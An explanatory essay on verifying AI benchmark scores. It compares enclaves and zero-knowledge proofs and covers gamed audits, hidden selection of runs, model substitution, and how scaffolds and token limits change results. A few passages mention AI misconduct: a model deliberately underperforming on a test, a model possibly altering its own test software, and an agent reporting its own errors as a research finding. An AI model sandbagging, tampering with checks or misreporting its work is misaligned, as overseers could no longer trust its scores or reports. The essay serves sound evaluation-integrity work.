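A benchmark enclave can be simpler than a commercial service, because it has two users, runs for a few hours and doesn't need to accept requests from the internet. Agent tasks add some complexity back, since the model has to run commands inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model altered its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the hashes they describe are taken when the software loads, so the enclave would need another program that keeps checking to detect later changes.

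### Enclaves and proofs compared

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | about 1% to 7% for large models in normal use | roughly 12 to 200 times the original run |
| Largest model in published tests | 744 billion parameters | 401 billion parameters |
| Version of the model | the developer's usual one | usually a rounded one |
| Tools and automatic graders | can run inside the enclave | need proofs of their own |
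| Evaluator holds the tasks | each side loads its own secret | one side has to reveal its secret to the other |
| What readers have to trust | the chip maker, its firmware, whoever controls the machine, and the agreed code | the checking program and the cryptography |
| Likely damage if it fails | a false score, leaked tasks and leaked weights | a false score |

For a long agent benchmark on a frontier model, a developer could use an enclave today at a reasonable cost, but not a zero-knowledge proof. A proof is better suited to short questions and to cases where readers have no reason to trust anyone who controls the hardware.

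The two kinds of evidence also age differently. A reader can check a proof as thoroughly in 2036 as in 2026, and only has to find out whether anyone has since discovered a fault in the program or broken the cryptography.

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about a single past event. A reader in 2036 can check the signature, but can't tell whether somebody had already stolen the key when the chip appeared to sign. An independent timestamp helps a little by ruling out forgeries made with a key stolen later. Signatures may also become easier to forge over time. Intel's attestations use a 256-bit elliptic curve, the type that Valsorda suspects is already broken.

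Public logs make old attestations more useful. Miller describes logs that record both attestations and code changes, so that when someone finds a security flaw, auditors can work out which past runs it affected. This requires the software's owners to preserve the old source code. It also requires a way to rebuild the software exactly, which Confidential Space did not offer in the pilot.

Running a test in an enclave takes little more computation than running it normally, so it is practical to repeat a doubtful result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. To fool a reader who requires attestations from every maker, a cheat would have to forge them all. But each extra enclave also holds a copy of the tasks and the weights, so breaking any one would be enough to steal both.

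## Could the developer have selected favourable tasks or runs?

A proof or an enclave can show that a particular model passed 124 of a particular 200 tasks. Readers usually want to know how well the model would do on other work of the same kind, and the 62% score could be a poor guide to that even if every hash matches and the grader is flawless. The developer may have trained the model to suit the test, picked tasks that suit the model, or run the test several times and reported the best result. A developer can do all of this without making a false statement, and some of it without meaning to.

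### A model made to pass

Some proposed zero-knowledge audits let a developer see the test data before it commits to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* works out what a dishonest developer could do with this. Its example is an insurer that has to prove its model decides claims accurately, but would like to deny as many claims as possible. The insurer builds its training data from the audit cases:

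1. It copies every audit case, with the correct decision.
2. Around each case it adds near-copies in which one number, such as the claimant's age, is very slightly higher or lower. It labels all of these "deny".
3. It trains a *decision tree*, a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, until the tree fits this data perfectly.

The tree gets every audit case right and denies almost everything else. The insurer can prove that its committed model did perfectly on the audit data. It can also prove that it trained the model correctly, because it manipulated only the training data. An auditor might ask for a statistical comparison between the training data and the audit data, but the insurer can add more copies of the audit cases to the training data until the two look alike.

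The researchers tried a version of this attack on six public datasets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. In one case the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same source. The attack still worked when the developer knew only a small part of the audit data in advance. The researchers also reviewed nine published schemes for proving that a model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable. The verdict on three of the six is conditional, because their descriptions suggest using public datasets but don't specify when the developer sees the data. The cryptography in these schemes works, but it proves something about only one dataset, and readers take it as a fact about the model.

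The main experiments used decision trees on tables of data, which are much easier to rig this way than a large language model. The results for neural networks are preliminary. Better evidence for language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Developers can collect many of the prompts that visitors type in. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve performance on other tasks.

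LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, so the result doesn't carry over to live voting by people. That is a fair defence of the Arena, but it doesn't help private benchmarks, which are also fixed sets and often have automatic graders. The models in this experiment improved by training on prompts that only resembled the test, and a developer that wrote its own 200 tasks could train on the tasks themselves.

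### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* is to do things in a strict order:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws the test cases at random.
3. The developer proves the committed model's score on those cases.

A developer can't tailor a model to test cases that are drawn after it fixes the weights. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes the same order without zero-knowledge proofs. Developers submit their models, or commit to a version of them, before seeing the tasks or learning what types to expect. Organisers run every model under the same conditions, then publish the tasks. They would also publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, but a salted hash of the tasks themselves would be safer, since some encrypted files can be decrypted to two different texts with different keys.

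A random sample also makes it possible to calculate how much a score guarantees. Let t be the error rate the auditor is willing to accept, n the number of test cases and δ (delta) a margin for bad luck. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. Then:

```
True error rate at most t        fails with probability  <= 2·exp(−2nδ²)
True error rate above t + 2δ     passes with probability <= 2·exp(−2nδ²)
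```

In the paper's example, with 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 points, both probabilities are below one in a thousand. If a model passes, its true error rate is therefore almost certainly no more than 4 points above the target.

With 200 tasks, the guarantee is much looser. Even if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of each mistake, δ is about 0.096, or nearly 10 points. Suppose the pass mark is 62%. A model that can do 72% of such tasks will pass at least 95% of the time, and a model that can do less than 52% will pass at most 5% of the time. A model between those rates could pass or fail. A pass therefore guarantees only a true rate about 10 points below the pass mark, and 19 points below the rate at which an honest developer could count on passing.

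The formula is cautious because it has to hold for every possible model. A calculation specific to 124 passes out of 200 puts the true rate at about 56% or higher, at the same confidence level. Still, the formula requires about 4,600 tasks to reduce the margin to 2 percentage points at a 5% risk. An insurer has that many claims on file, but very few developers have that many engineering tasks, and every additional task makes the proof take longer to compute.

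The second step is the larger difficulty, because somebody has to draw tasks that the developer has never seen. A developer whose private benchmark is made from its own engineering work has seen all the tasks. Reusing a task set makes this worse. According to the paper, a secure audit is unlikely once the developer has learned much of the test data from an earlier round. A developer that tests every new model on the same committed set probably didn't choose the tasks to favour later models, but it has had time to fit those models to the tasks.

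### An alarm for leaked answers

When nobody can keep a test fresh, its maker can still try to detect cheating. *CapBencher*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, does this by making a perfect score impossible. Each question has several correct answers, but the answer key contains only one, chosen at random.

Suppose a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30. Both 23 and 29 are right, but the key lists only 29. A model that answers correctly without having seen the key has a 50% chance of matching it. Over 200 such questions, it would average 100 matches and reach 120 by luck only about 0.3% of the time, so a model that reaches 120 has probably learned from the key. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and the paper reports that it detected overfitting across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods.

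The method detects leaked answers only when a model scores above the ceiling. A weak model that can answer 40% of these questions should score about 20%, and leaked answers could raise that to 45%, which is still below the ceiling. The method also suits questions with short answers better than engineering tasks, where a good grader accepts any repair that works.

### Drawing tasks from a pool

A developer that writes its own tasks can still give up control over which ones are used in the test. It commits to a pool of 1,000 tasks and names a public random value that doesn't exist yet, such as the hash of a future Bitcoin block. When the value appears, a published program uses it to draw 200 tasks. If the model would pass 62% of the whole pool, there is a 95% chance that its score on the 200 will be within about 6 points of 62%. The developer has to name the value in advance, because otherwise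 it could wait for a draw it liked. It also has to account for any other pools it has committed to, because otherwise it could choose whichever pool gave it a draw it liked.

The same random value can select 50 more tasks for the developer to open, so that outsiders can look for defects. A task might give away its answer in the instructions, for example, or have a grader that passes anything. If 5% of the pool is defective, 50 opened tasks will include at least one bad one about 93% of the time:

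| Defective tasks in the pool of 1,000 | Chance that the 50 opened tasks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | almost 100% |
| 50 (5%) | 93% |
| 10 (1%) | 40% |

If reviewers find nothing wrong with any of the 50, they can be about 95% confident that less than 6% of the pool is defective. A developer that can't publish 50 pieces of its own code could let an auditor read them confidentially.

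Even a small share of faulty questions can matter when two models have similar scores. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but that Llama made eight times as many as Claude after researchers removed the faulty questions.

### A fair draw from a lopsided pool

Reviewers can find faults in the tasks they open, but they cannot detect that other tasks were never written. Suppose half of a company's research work consists of well-defined repairs, of which the model can do 80%, and the other half consists of open-ended investigations, of which it can do 20%. Its pass rate on all the work would be 50%. Engineers find repairs easier to turn into tasks, so the pool ends up with 700 repairs and 300 investigations, and the expected score on any random draw from it is 62%. The score is 12 points too high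 even though every task is genuine and reviewers would find no fault in the ones they opened.

The research group Epoch AI has tested how much the choice of tasks matters by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on those that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark with automatic grading would rarely include a task where a model could make that mistake.

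Epoch also maintains an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on this index in October, but both scored 65% on Epoch's own work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised work of this quality from an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

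These tests are small. The October round had only 11 tasks, so the tie could partly be luck, and Epoch's work is not AI engineering. But if a model's lead on a broad collection of benchmarks can disappear on one organisation's daily work, a score on 200 tasks the developer chose could also differ substantially from the performance its engineers would see in their work.

Task selection can also lower a model's score. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. That is sensible for a test meant to show what models still can't do, but it lowers the average. A developer that keeps replacing solved tasks with harder ones will report flat scores even if its models are improving quickly.

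### Committing to the work itself

The developer could remove much of its discretion over task selection by committing to a record of its engineering jobs instead of to the benchmark tasks. When an engineer takes on a job, the developer's software would add a salted hash of the request to a list, and when the job ends it would add a second hash with the code and the result. The developer would timestamp the Merkle root of the list every day. Later, a public random value would select jobs from the list, and engineers would have to turn those jobs into tasks, so they could not pass over the awkward ones. Recording jobs at the start matters because engineers often abandon the hardest ones, and a list of finished work would leave them out.

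Some jobs won't convert into tasks, and the developer should report how many. Suppose it has to draw 300 jobs to get 200 usable tasks, and the model passes 124 of those tasks, or 62%. Its pass rate on all 300 jobs could be anywhere from 41%, if it would have failed the other 100, to 75%, if it would have passed them all. That range is wide, but a reader who sees only the 62% doesn't know that a third of the jobs are missing.

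A company could still influence the list because it decides what counts as a job. For example, it could enter ten small fixes separately and a two-month investigation as a single item. Weighting each job by the hours spent on it would help. A company could also keep some work off the list, which an auditor might catch by comparing the list with the company's code changes and computing bills. The hashing would take almost no effort, but engineers would need much more time to build tasks from jobs that don't lend themselves to it.

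A running list also supplies jobs that the developer can't have trained its model on, which commit-sample-prove needs and a finished pool can't provide. If the developer commits to its model on 1 March, for example, the draw can be limited to jobs that began after that date. It may take weeks or months to collect enough new jobs, so the score may arrive after the model's release. Engineers will probably use the new model for some of those jobs, and the record should note where they did.

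### The best of many runs

Even with a fair set of tasks, a developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found this happening on Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10. The Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they did not release.

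To see how much a developer could gain by luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the advantage of testing many variants, but they report it as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text, which are hard to reconcile.

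LMArena rejects the larger figure because the result of such a simulation depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates that a developer gains about 11 points from 50 variants once they have 3,000 votes. It also points out, correctly, that the two identical models' margins of error overlap. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer with 27 entries can choose among scores that differ by chance in this way. Neither side is neutral, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

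LMArena's best argument is that votes cast after a model's release pull a lucky score back towards its true level. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, the company planned to label the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would require LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

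The developer runs a private benchmark and publishes the score, and no new votes come in afterwards to average out any luck. If a model can do 62% of such tasks, its score on 200 random ones has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 points, which is roughly how far the score will typically be from 62%. If the developer tests ten equally good models, each on its own random set, the best score will on average be too high by 1.54 standard errors, or about 5 points, so the developer would announce about 67%.

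| Independent tests of equally good models | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points |
| 27 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 8.6 points |

A developer that prefers a low score can report the worst of the ten, which will be around 57%.

These figures assume that luck affects each model's score independently. But the developer would probably run all ten models on the same 200 tasks, and an easy set of tasks would raise every model's score. Models that share most of their training also tend to fail on the same tasks. Yang and Chen (2026) model this effect in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* If the scores of two variants have a correlation of ρ (rho) in their model, the gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the scenarios they consider, picking the best of 27 related variants gains as much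 from luck as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

The correlation is hard to estimate even with full access to the models. For one family of small Qwen models, Yang and Chen estimated it at 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random element, and at 0.92 when they treated whole school and university subjects as the random element. In the example, the first figure would reduce the gain from ten tries to 3.9 points and the second to 1.5. Outsiders can't estimate the correlation because they never see the losing variants.

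Outsiders don't know the number of hidden tries either, so Yang and Chen ask how many there could have been before a published result no longer supported its claim. The same approach works for the 62%. If the developer claims that its model can do more than half of such tasks, 124 passes out of 200 would support this at the usual 5% significance level, even if the developer had hidden a hundred independent tries. If it claims more than 55%, the evidence is sufficient if there was only one try, but falls just short if there were two.

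Score gaps that are too small to support a ranking are often a bigger problem than hidden tries. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases the gap was too small to support the claim, even if nobody had selected anything. Publishing a margin of error with each score would prevent more misreadings than most of the cryptography could.

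Cruz and Aji's rules would limit selection by allowing each developer one entry, with the number of runs and the policy on retries fixed beforehand. This works when somebody else holds the tasks, but a developer that holds its own could privately run ten candidate models on all 1,000 tasks in its pool, commit to the best one, and only then let a random value draw the 200 for the test. The draw would be fair, but the developer would already have used the pool to choose the model. The standard error on 1,000 tasks is about 1.5 points, so luck in that choice could add up to about 2 points to the score.

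Jobs that began after the commitment would remove this luck, as new votes do on a leaderboard, because the developer could not have tested models on them beforehand. But a developer could also commit to ten models on the same day, wait for the new jobs, and announce only the best result. The developer therefore has to record commitments to models in the same public registry as commitments to tasks, and report a score for every committed model.

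## Was the right model tested at full strength?

Even with a fair set of tasks and a full account of the runs, the 62% applies only to one set of weights in one setup. Most readers want to apply the score more widely. A customer wants to know how good the model on sale is, and a regulator may want to know the best performance anyone could get from it. The developer may have tested a different model from the one it sells, or tested the right model in a way that limited its performance.

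### What a hash of the weights fixes

The developer can commit to its weights in the same way as to its tasks, by hashing the file with a salt. If a score and a later answer are both proved against that commitment, they came from the same weights, down to the last bit. But a customer's answer depends on more than the weights file, and the developer can change most of the rest without changing the hash:

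| Change after the test | Does the hash of the weights file change? |
|---|---|
| The server rounds the weights to fewer bits as it loads them | no |
| A new system prompt (the standing instructions before each conversation) | no |
| New filters that block some questions or answers | no |
| New tools, such as web search | no |
| Further training that rewrites the weights | yes, completely, even if the effect is tiny |
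| Further training saved as a small add-on file | no |

A useful commitment for a product would therefore cover the whole list. A zero-knowledge proof of the score fixes the arithmetic of the test run, but it doesn't cover how the company's servers later run the model for customers.

A hash also contains no information about the developer's other models. The developer could truthfully prove a score for one model while its engineers use a stronger one internally. This matters for tests of AI research ability, because part of the risk comes from what a developer's own staff can do with an unreleased model.

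### The Maverick that nobody could download

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena leaderboard, enough for second place. But it credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had not released.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers being judged. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It dropped to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, although many of the models in between had similar scores.

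A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, optimised for chat, also performed well on LMArena, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said users saw uneven quality because services were still adjusting their software. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

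Yann LeCun gave a harsher account when he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

A published hash of the weights LMArena tested would have let anyone check that the released weights were different. This would have helped only a little, because Meta had already disclosed the difference and many readers missed it. It would have helped more for leaderboards to require matching hashes before listing a score under a product's name. Even that requirement would have failed if Meta had produced the chatty style with a system prompt alone, because the weights would have been identical.

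### Proving later answers against the same commitment

When the weights are secret, outsiders can't hash the deployed model. They can still use the challenges South and colleagues proposed, and can reduce the computation needed by challenging only a random sample of answers. A company that uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests has a 96% chance of failing at least one of 30 random challenges, provided that the committed model could not have given the same answers.

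That condition is hard to meet. If an answer is a single letter, the committed model might well have given it too. If the company can choose its secret system prompt after the challenge, it can pass every time by taking the cheap model's answer, writing a prompt that tells the committed model to repeat it word for word, and proving the result. The company therefore has to commit to the prompt, the sampling settings and the source of randomness before it answers. Its service also has to use the same rounded arithmetic as the proof, or honest answers will fail the check.

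An enclave that serves only the tested weights, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed, avoids most of these problems for people who trust the hardware.

### Comparing answers statistically

Outsiders can also test for a substituted model without the company's help, by comparing what it writes with what the real model writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that uses only text. A user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. The test then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and combines three averages:

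```
distance =  matches between two reference answers
          + matches between two service answers
          - 2 x matches between a reference answer and a service answer
```

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24, or 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the user can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a random split produces a distance at least that large.

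With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been rounded or given a hidden statistical watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

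Those services weren't trying to evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that are. When only 20% of the answers came from a rounded model, the same kind of test did no better than chance. A company can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to tell full-precision models from 8-bit versions, and these were right about 50% of the time. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy when they used similar classifiers to tell unrelated models apart.

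Substituting an 8-bit version of a model may not lower scores much on short questions. In the same study, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. The loss could be larger on long engineering tasks.

Honest companies make detection harder too, because they choose different sampling settings and system prompts and rarely document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) adapts two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, to tolerate this variation. Neither adapted test ever detected a service that used a cheaper model for 10% of 200 requests.

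*API-TAIL* proposes a different test, which measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look out of place. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 conditions. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 honest services. In one of the failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run by the model's own developer with default settings. The test never caught this substitution at the 10% rate and caught it 7% of the time at 25%. When an outside company ran the same substitute with its default settings, the test caught it 69% of the time.

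Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected a small model rounded to 4 bits in 42% of answers to a prompt that allowed many different replies, but in 6% of answers to a more restrictive prompt, which is about the same as the false-alarm rate.

There is evidence that model substitution happens in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied companies that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check is strong evidence that the reseller served a different model, but it doesn't prove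 that the reseller intended to deceive.

All these tests need a trustworthy reference. For open models the reference is the published weights, and for a reseller it is the original company's service. If the developer in the example has never released its model, outsiders have nothing to compare the product with. The developer could provide a reference by running the committed weights in an enclave that outsiders can query. Outsiders could then send the same fresh prompts to the enclave and the product. The enclave would have to use the product's system prompt and settings, because otherwise a difference caused by those would look like a substituted model.

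### One model, many scores

Even if everyone agrees on which weights were tested, the score depends on how hard the developer tried to get the best out of them, an effort researchers call *elicitation*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a corrected version with 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, but 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 got the top score, 100%, in CORE-Agent. A developer that tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have underestimated its score by at least 43.6 percentage points, and could not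 have predicted this from the scaffold's result with Claude.

The choice of scaffold, or harness, also makes a large difference in software repair. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports differences of 20 points or more between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

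Most comparisons of a model across scaffolds use a single run in each, so luck may account for part of the difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and also ran each model again with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome about 13% of the time, and so did repeating the run. On a larger set of tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were no more than 5 points.

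| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reproducing research | 51.3% (CORE-Agent) | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reproducing research | 82.1% (OpenCode) | 100% (CORE-Agent) | Nadgir and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (standard) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
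| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard bugs, two runs | 46% (mini-SWE-agent) | 60% (OpenCode) | Liu and Han |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 445 bugs | 70.1% (OpenCode) | 79.3% (mini-SWE-agent) | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 bugs | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% (Claude Code) | Liu and Han |

The results are consistent with each other if competent scaffolds produce similar scores but a poor match between model and scaffold can lower scores substantially. Qwen's low score in OpenCode coincided with replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A developer could easily introduce faults like these by accident, and one that wanted a low score could leave them in.

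Other recent work supports the view that good scaffolds are often interchangeable. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's default scaffolds, and neither product outperformed the default with the model it was built for. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found almost no difference in accuracy for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 across three scaffolds, although Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

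This holds more for some kinds of task than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench and 0.15 on a test of web browsing, though the second figure is very uncertain.

Published comparisons often mix scaffolds. Google discloses in *Model Evaluation* (2026) that it ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro in an internal version of its own scaffold, and that scores for rival models come from their developers unless it says otherwise. Readers can't rerun Google's test in the same scaffold because that version isn't public.

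### How many tokens is enough?

A limit on tokens can hide an ability completely. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has a simulated computer network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested could complete it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so the model appears to fail at the work that matters most for judging whether it can do research alone. Across seven benchmarks, higher limits raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*.

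MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that using more tokens brings diminishing returns, and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens for the models of each period. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one, so most failures happened even though the agent had room to continue.

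The developer's 200 tasks used about a million tokens each. At 30 million each, the total would be 6 billion, and a Sable proof that took 56 days on one GPU would take more than four and a half years. A developer that wants a proof therefore has a reason to set a low token limit, even if it isn't seeking a low score.

### At least 124, but not at most

These differences matter more for some claims than for others. Let score(W, b) be the number of tasks that a model with weights W passes in setup b, which includes the scaffold, the prompt, the token limit and the number of attempts. Suppose the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can pass 140 of the 200 tasks, or 70%:

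```
The proof shows         score(W, b0) = 124, for the setup b0 that ran
It follows that         some setup reaches at least 124
It doesn't follow that  no setup reaches 140
```

A sound proof of one run can show that a system can score at least that high, but not that the model could not do better with a different setup. Ruling that out would mean testing every possible setup, including those nobody has invented yet. Ordinary tests have the same limit, but a valid proof may make a low score look more conclusive than it is.

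The proof is therefore much more useful for advertising a model than for showing that it is safe. A developer advertising a model has a strong incentive to search for the best setup, and the proof shows what that setup achieved. A developer that hopes to stay below 140 has an incentive to stop searching early. Requiring it to prove the exact score prevents it from understating the run's result, but it can still run the model badly.

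The measured differences between scaffolds suggest how much margin is needed. If a better scaffold added 5 points, the model in the example would score 67%, still below the threshold. With the 9-point difference measured for Qwen, the example model would score 71%, and with the 14-point difference for DeepSeek, 76%. A model can also deliberately underperform on a test, and a proof would then confirm the low score without revealing the reason.

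A representative test can support an upper limit as well as a lower one, within the usual margin of error, if the claim is only about a particular product with a fixed scaffold and token limit that users can't change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends keeping claims about a product separate from claims about the model itself, and testing several scaffolds for the latter. This exception rarely covers danger thresholds, because customers with programming access can build their own scaffolds, the developer's staff can use whatever they like, and a thief with a copy of the weights faces no such limits.

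### Narrowing the gap

A developer that commits to the scaffold and token limit before the test can't choose them after seeing the results, but it can still commit to poor ones. Publishing them would let experts object. It would also help to bar developers from using a weaker setup for their safety tests than for their launch pages. Under that rule, a developer that advertises a score of 75% with ten million tokens per task couldn't base a safety decision on a score of 62% with one million.

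The developer could also report scores at several token limits, such as one, three and ten million. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, readers know that the true maximum is higher. A flat curve is more reassuring, but not conclusive. For example, no model would have completed AISI's simulated network at any of those three limits.

To check that a scaffold works, the developer could run an older public model in it and compare the result with that model's best known score. This would catch a broken tool or a missing connection, but not a scaffold that suits the older model and not the new one, as CORE-Agent suited Claude and not GPT-5.4.

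Letting outsiders supply the scaffold removes the developer's control over it, and METR's comparison suggests that outsiders can match the companies' own products. But they would need time with the model to adapt their scaffolds to it. Ideally, several groups would try, and the highest score would count. Taking the highest score slightly overstates a model's ability, but that is a sensible way to err in a safety test. An enclave could run the scaffolds with the committed weights on the hidden tasks without revealing the weights or the tasks to the outsiders.

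The commitment to the weights also keeps this kind of testing useful after release. If somebody builds a better scaffold in 2027, the developer can run the 2026 weights in it, and readers can confirm that any gain came from the new setup and not from further training. Suppose twenty teams spend a month on those weights and the best score is 130. That would be good evidence that people with similar skill, time and access could not reach 140. It would be weaker evidence about a thief, who could also retrain the weights.

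## Who would run such a scheme and enforce the reveal?

The safeguards described so far need people outside the developer to keep the registry, read the tasks that the developer opens, and respond if it never opens the rest.

### From registration to reveal

The schedule below uses invented dates to show how the parts of the scheme work together for the developer with the 62% score. The developer has written 1,000 tasks, and a public random value will determine which 200 are drawn.

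| Date | Step | Who acts | Who holds the secret | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Register the plan | The developer files it and the registry publishes it | Nothing is secret yet | The scoring rule, number of runs, token limit and opening date |
| 8 March | Commit to the pool, graders, scaffold and model | The developer | The developer, with a sealed copy of all but the weights at an escrow agent | Timestamped hashes |
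| 10 March | Draw 200 tasks to run and 50 to inspect | A published program, using a Bitcoin block that the plan named | The developer | The block's hash, with which anyone can repeat the draw |
| 10 to 24 March | Run the test | The developer, in an enclave on another company's machines | The developer and the enclave | An attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof if the tasks are short |
| 10 to 24 March | Log every attempt | The scaffold writes the log and the developer publishes its hash every hour | The developer | A series of timestamped hashes |
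| 31 March | Publish the score | The developer | The developer | 124 out of 200, a margin of error, and a count of crashed and repeated attempts |
| April | Open a sample | The auditor reads the 50 tasks and the transcripts of 31 passes | The developer and the auditor | The auditor's signed report |
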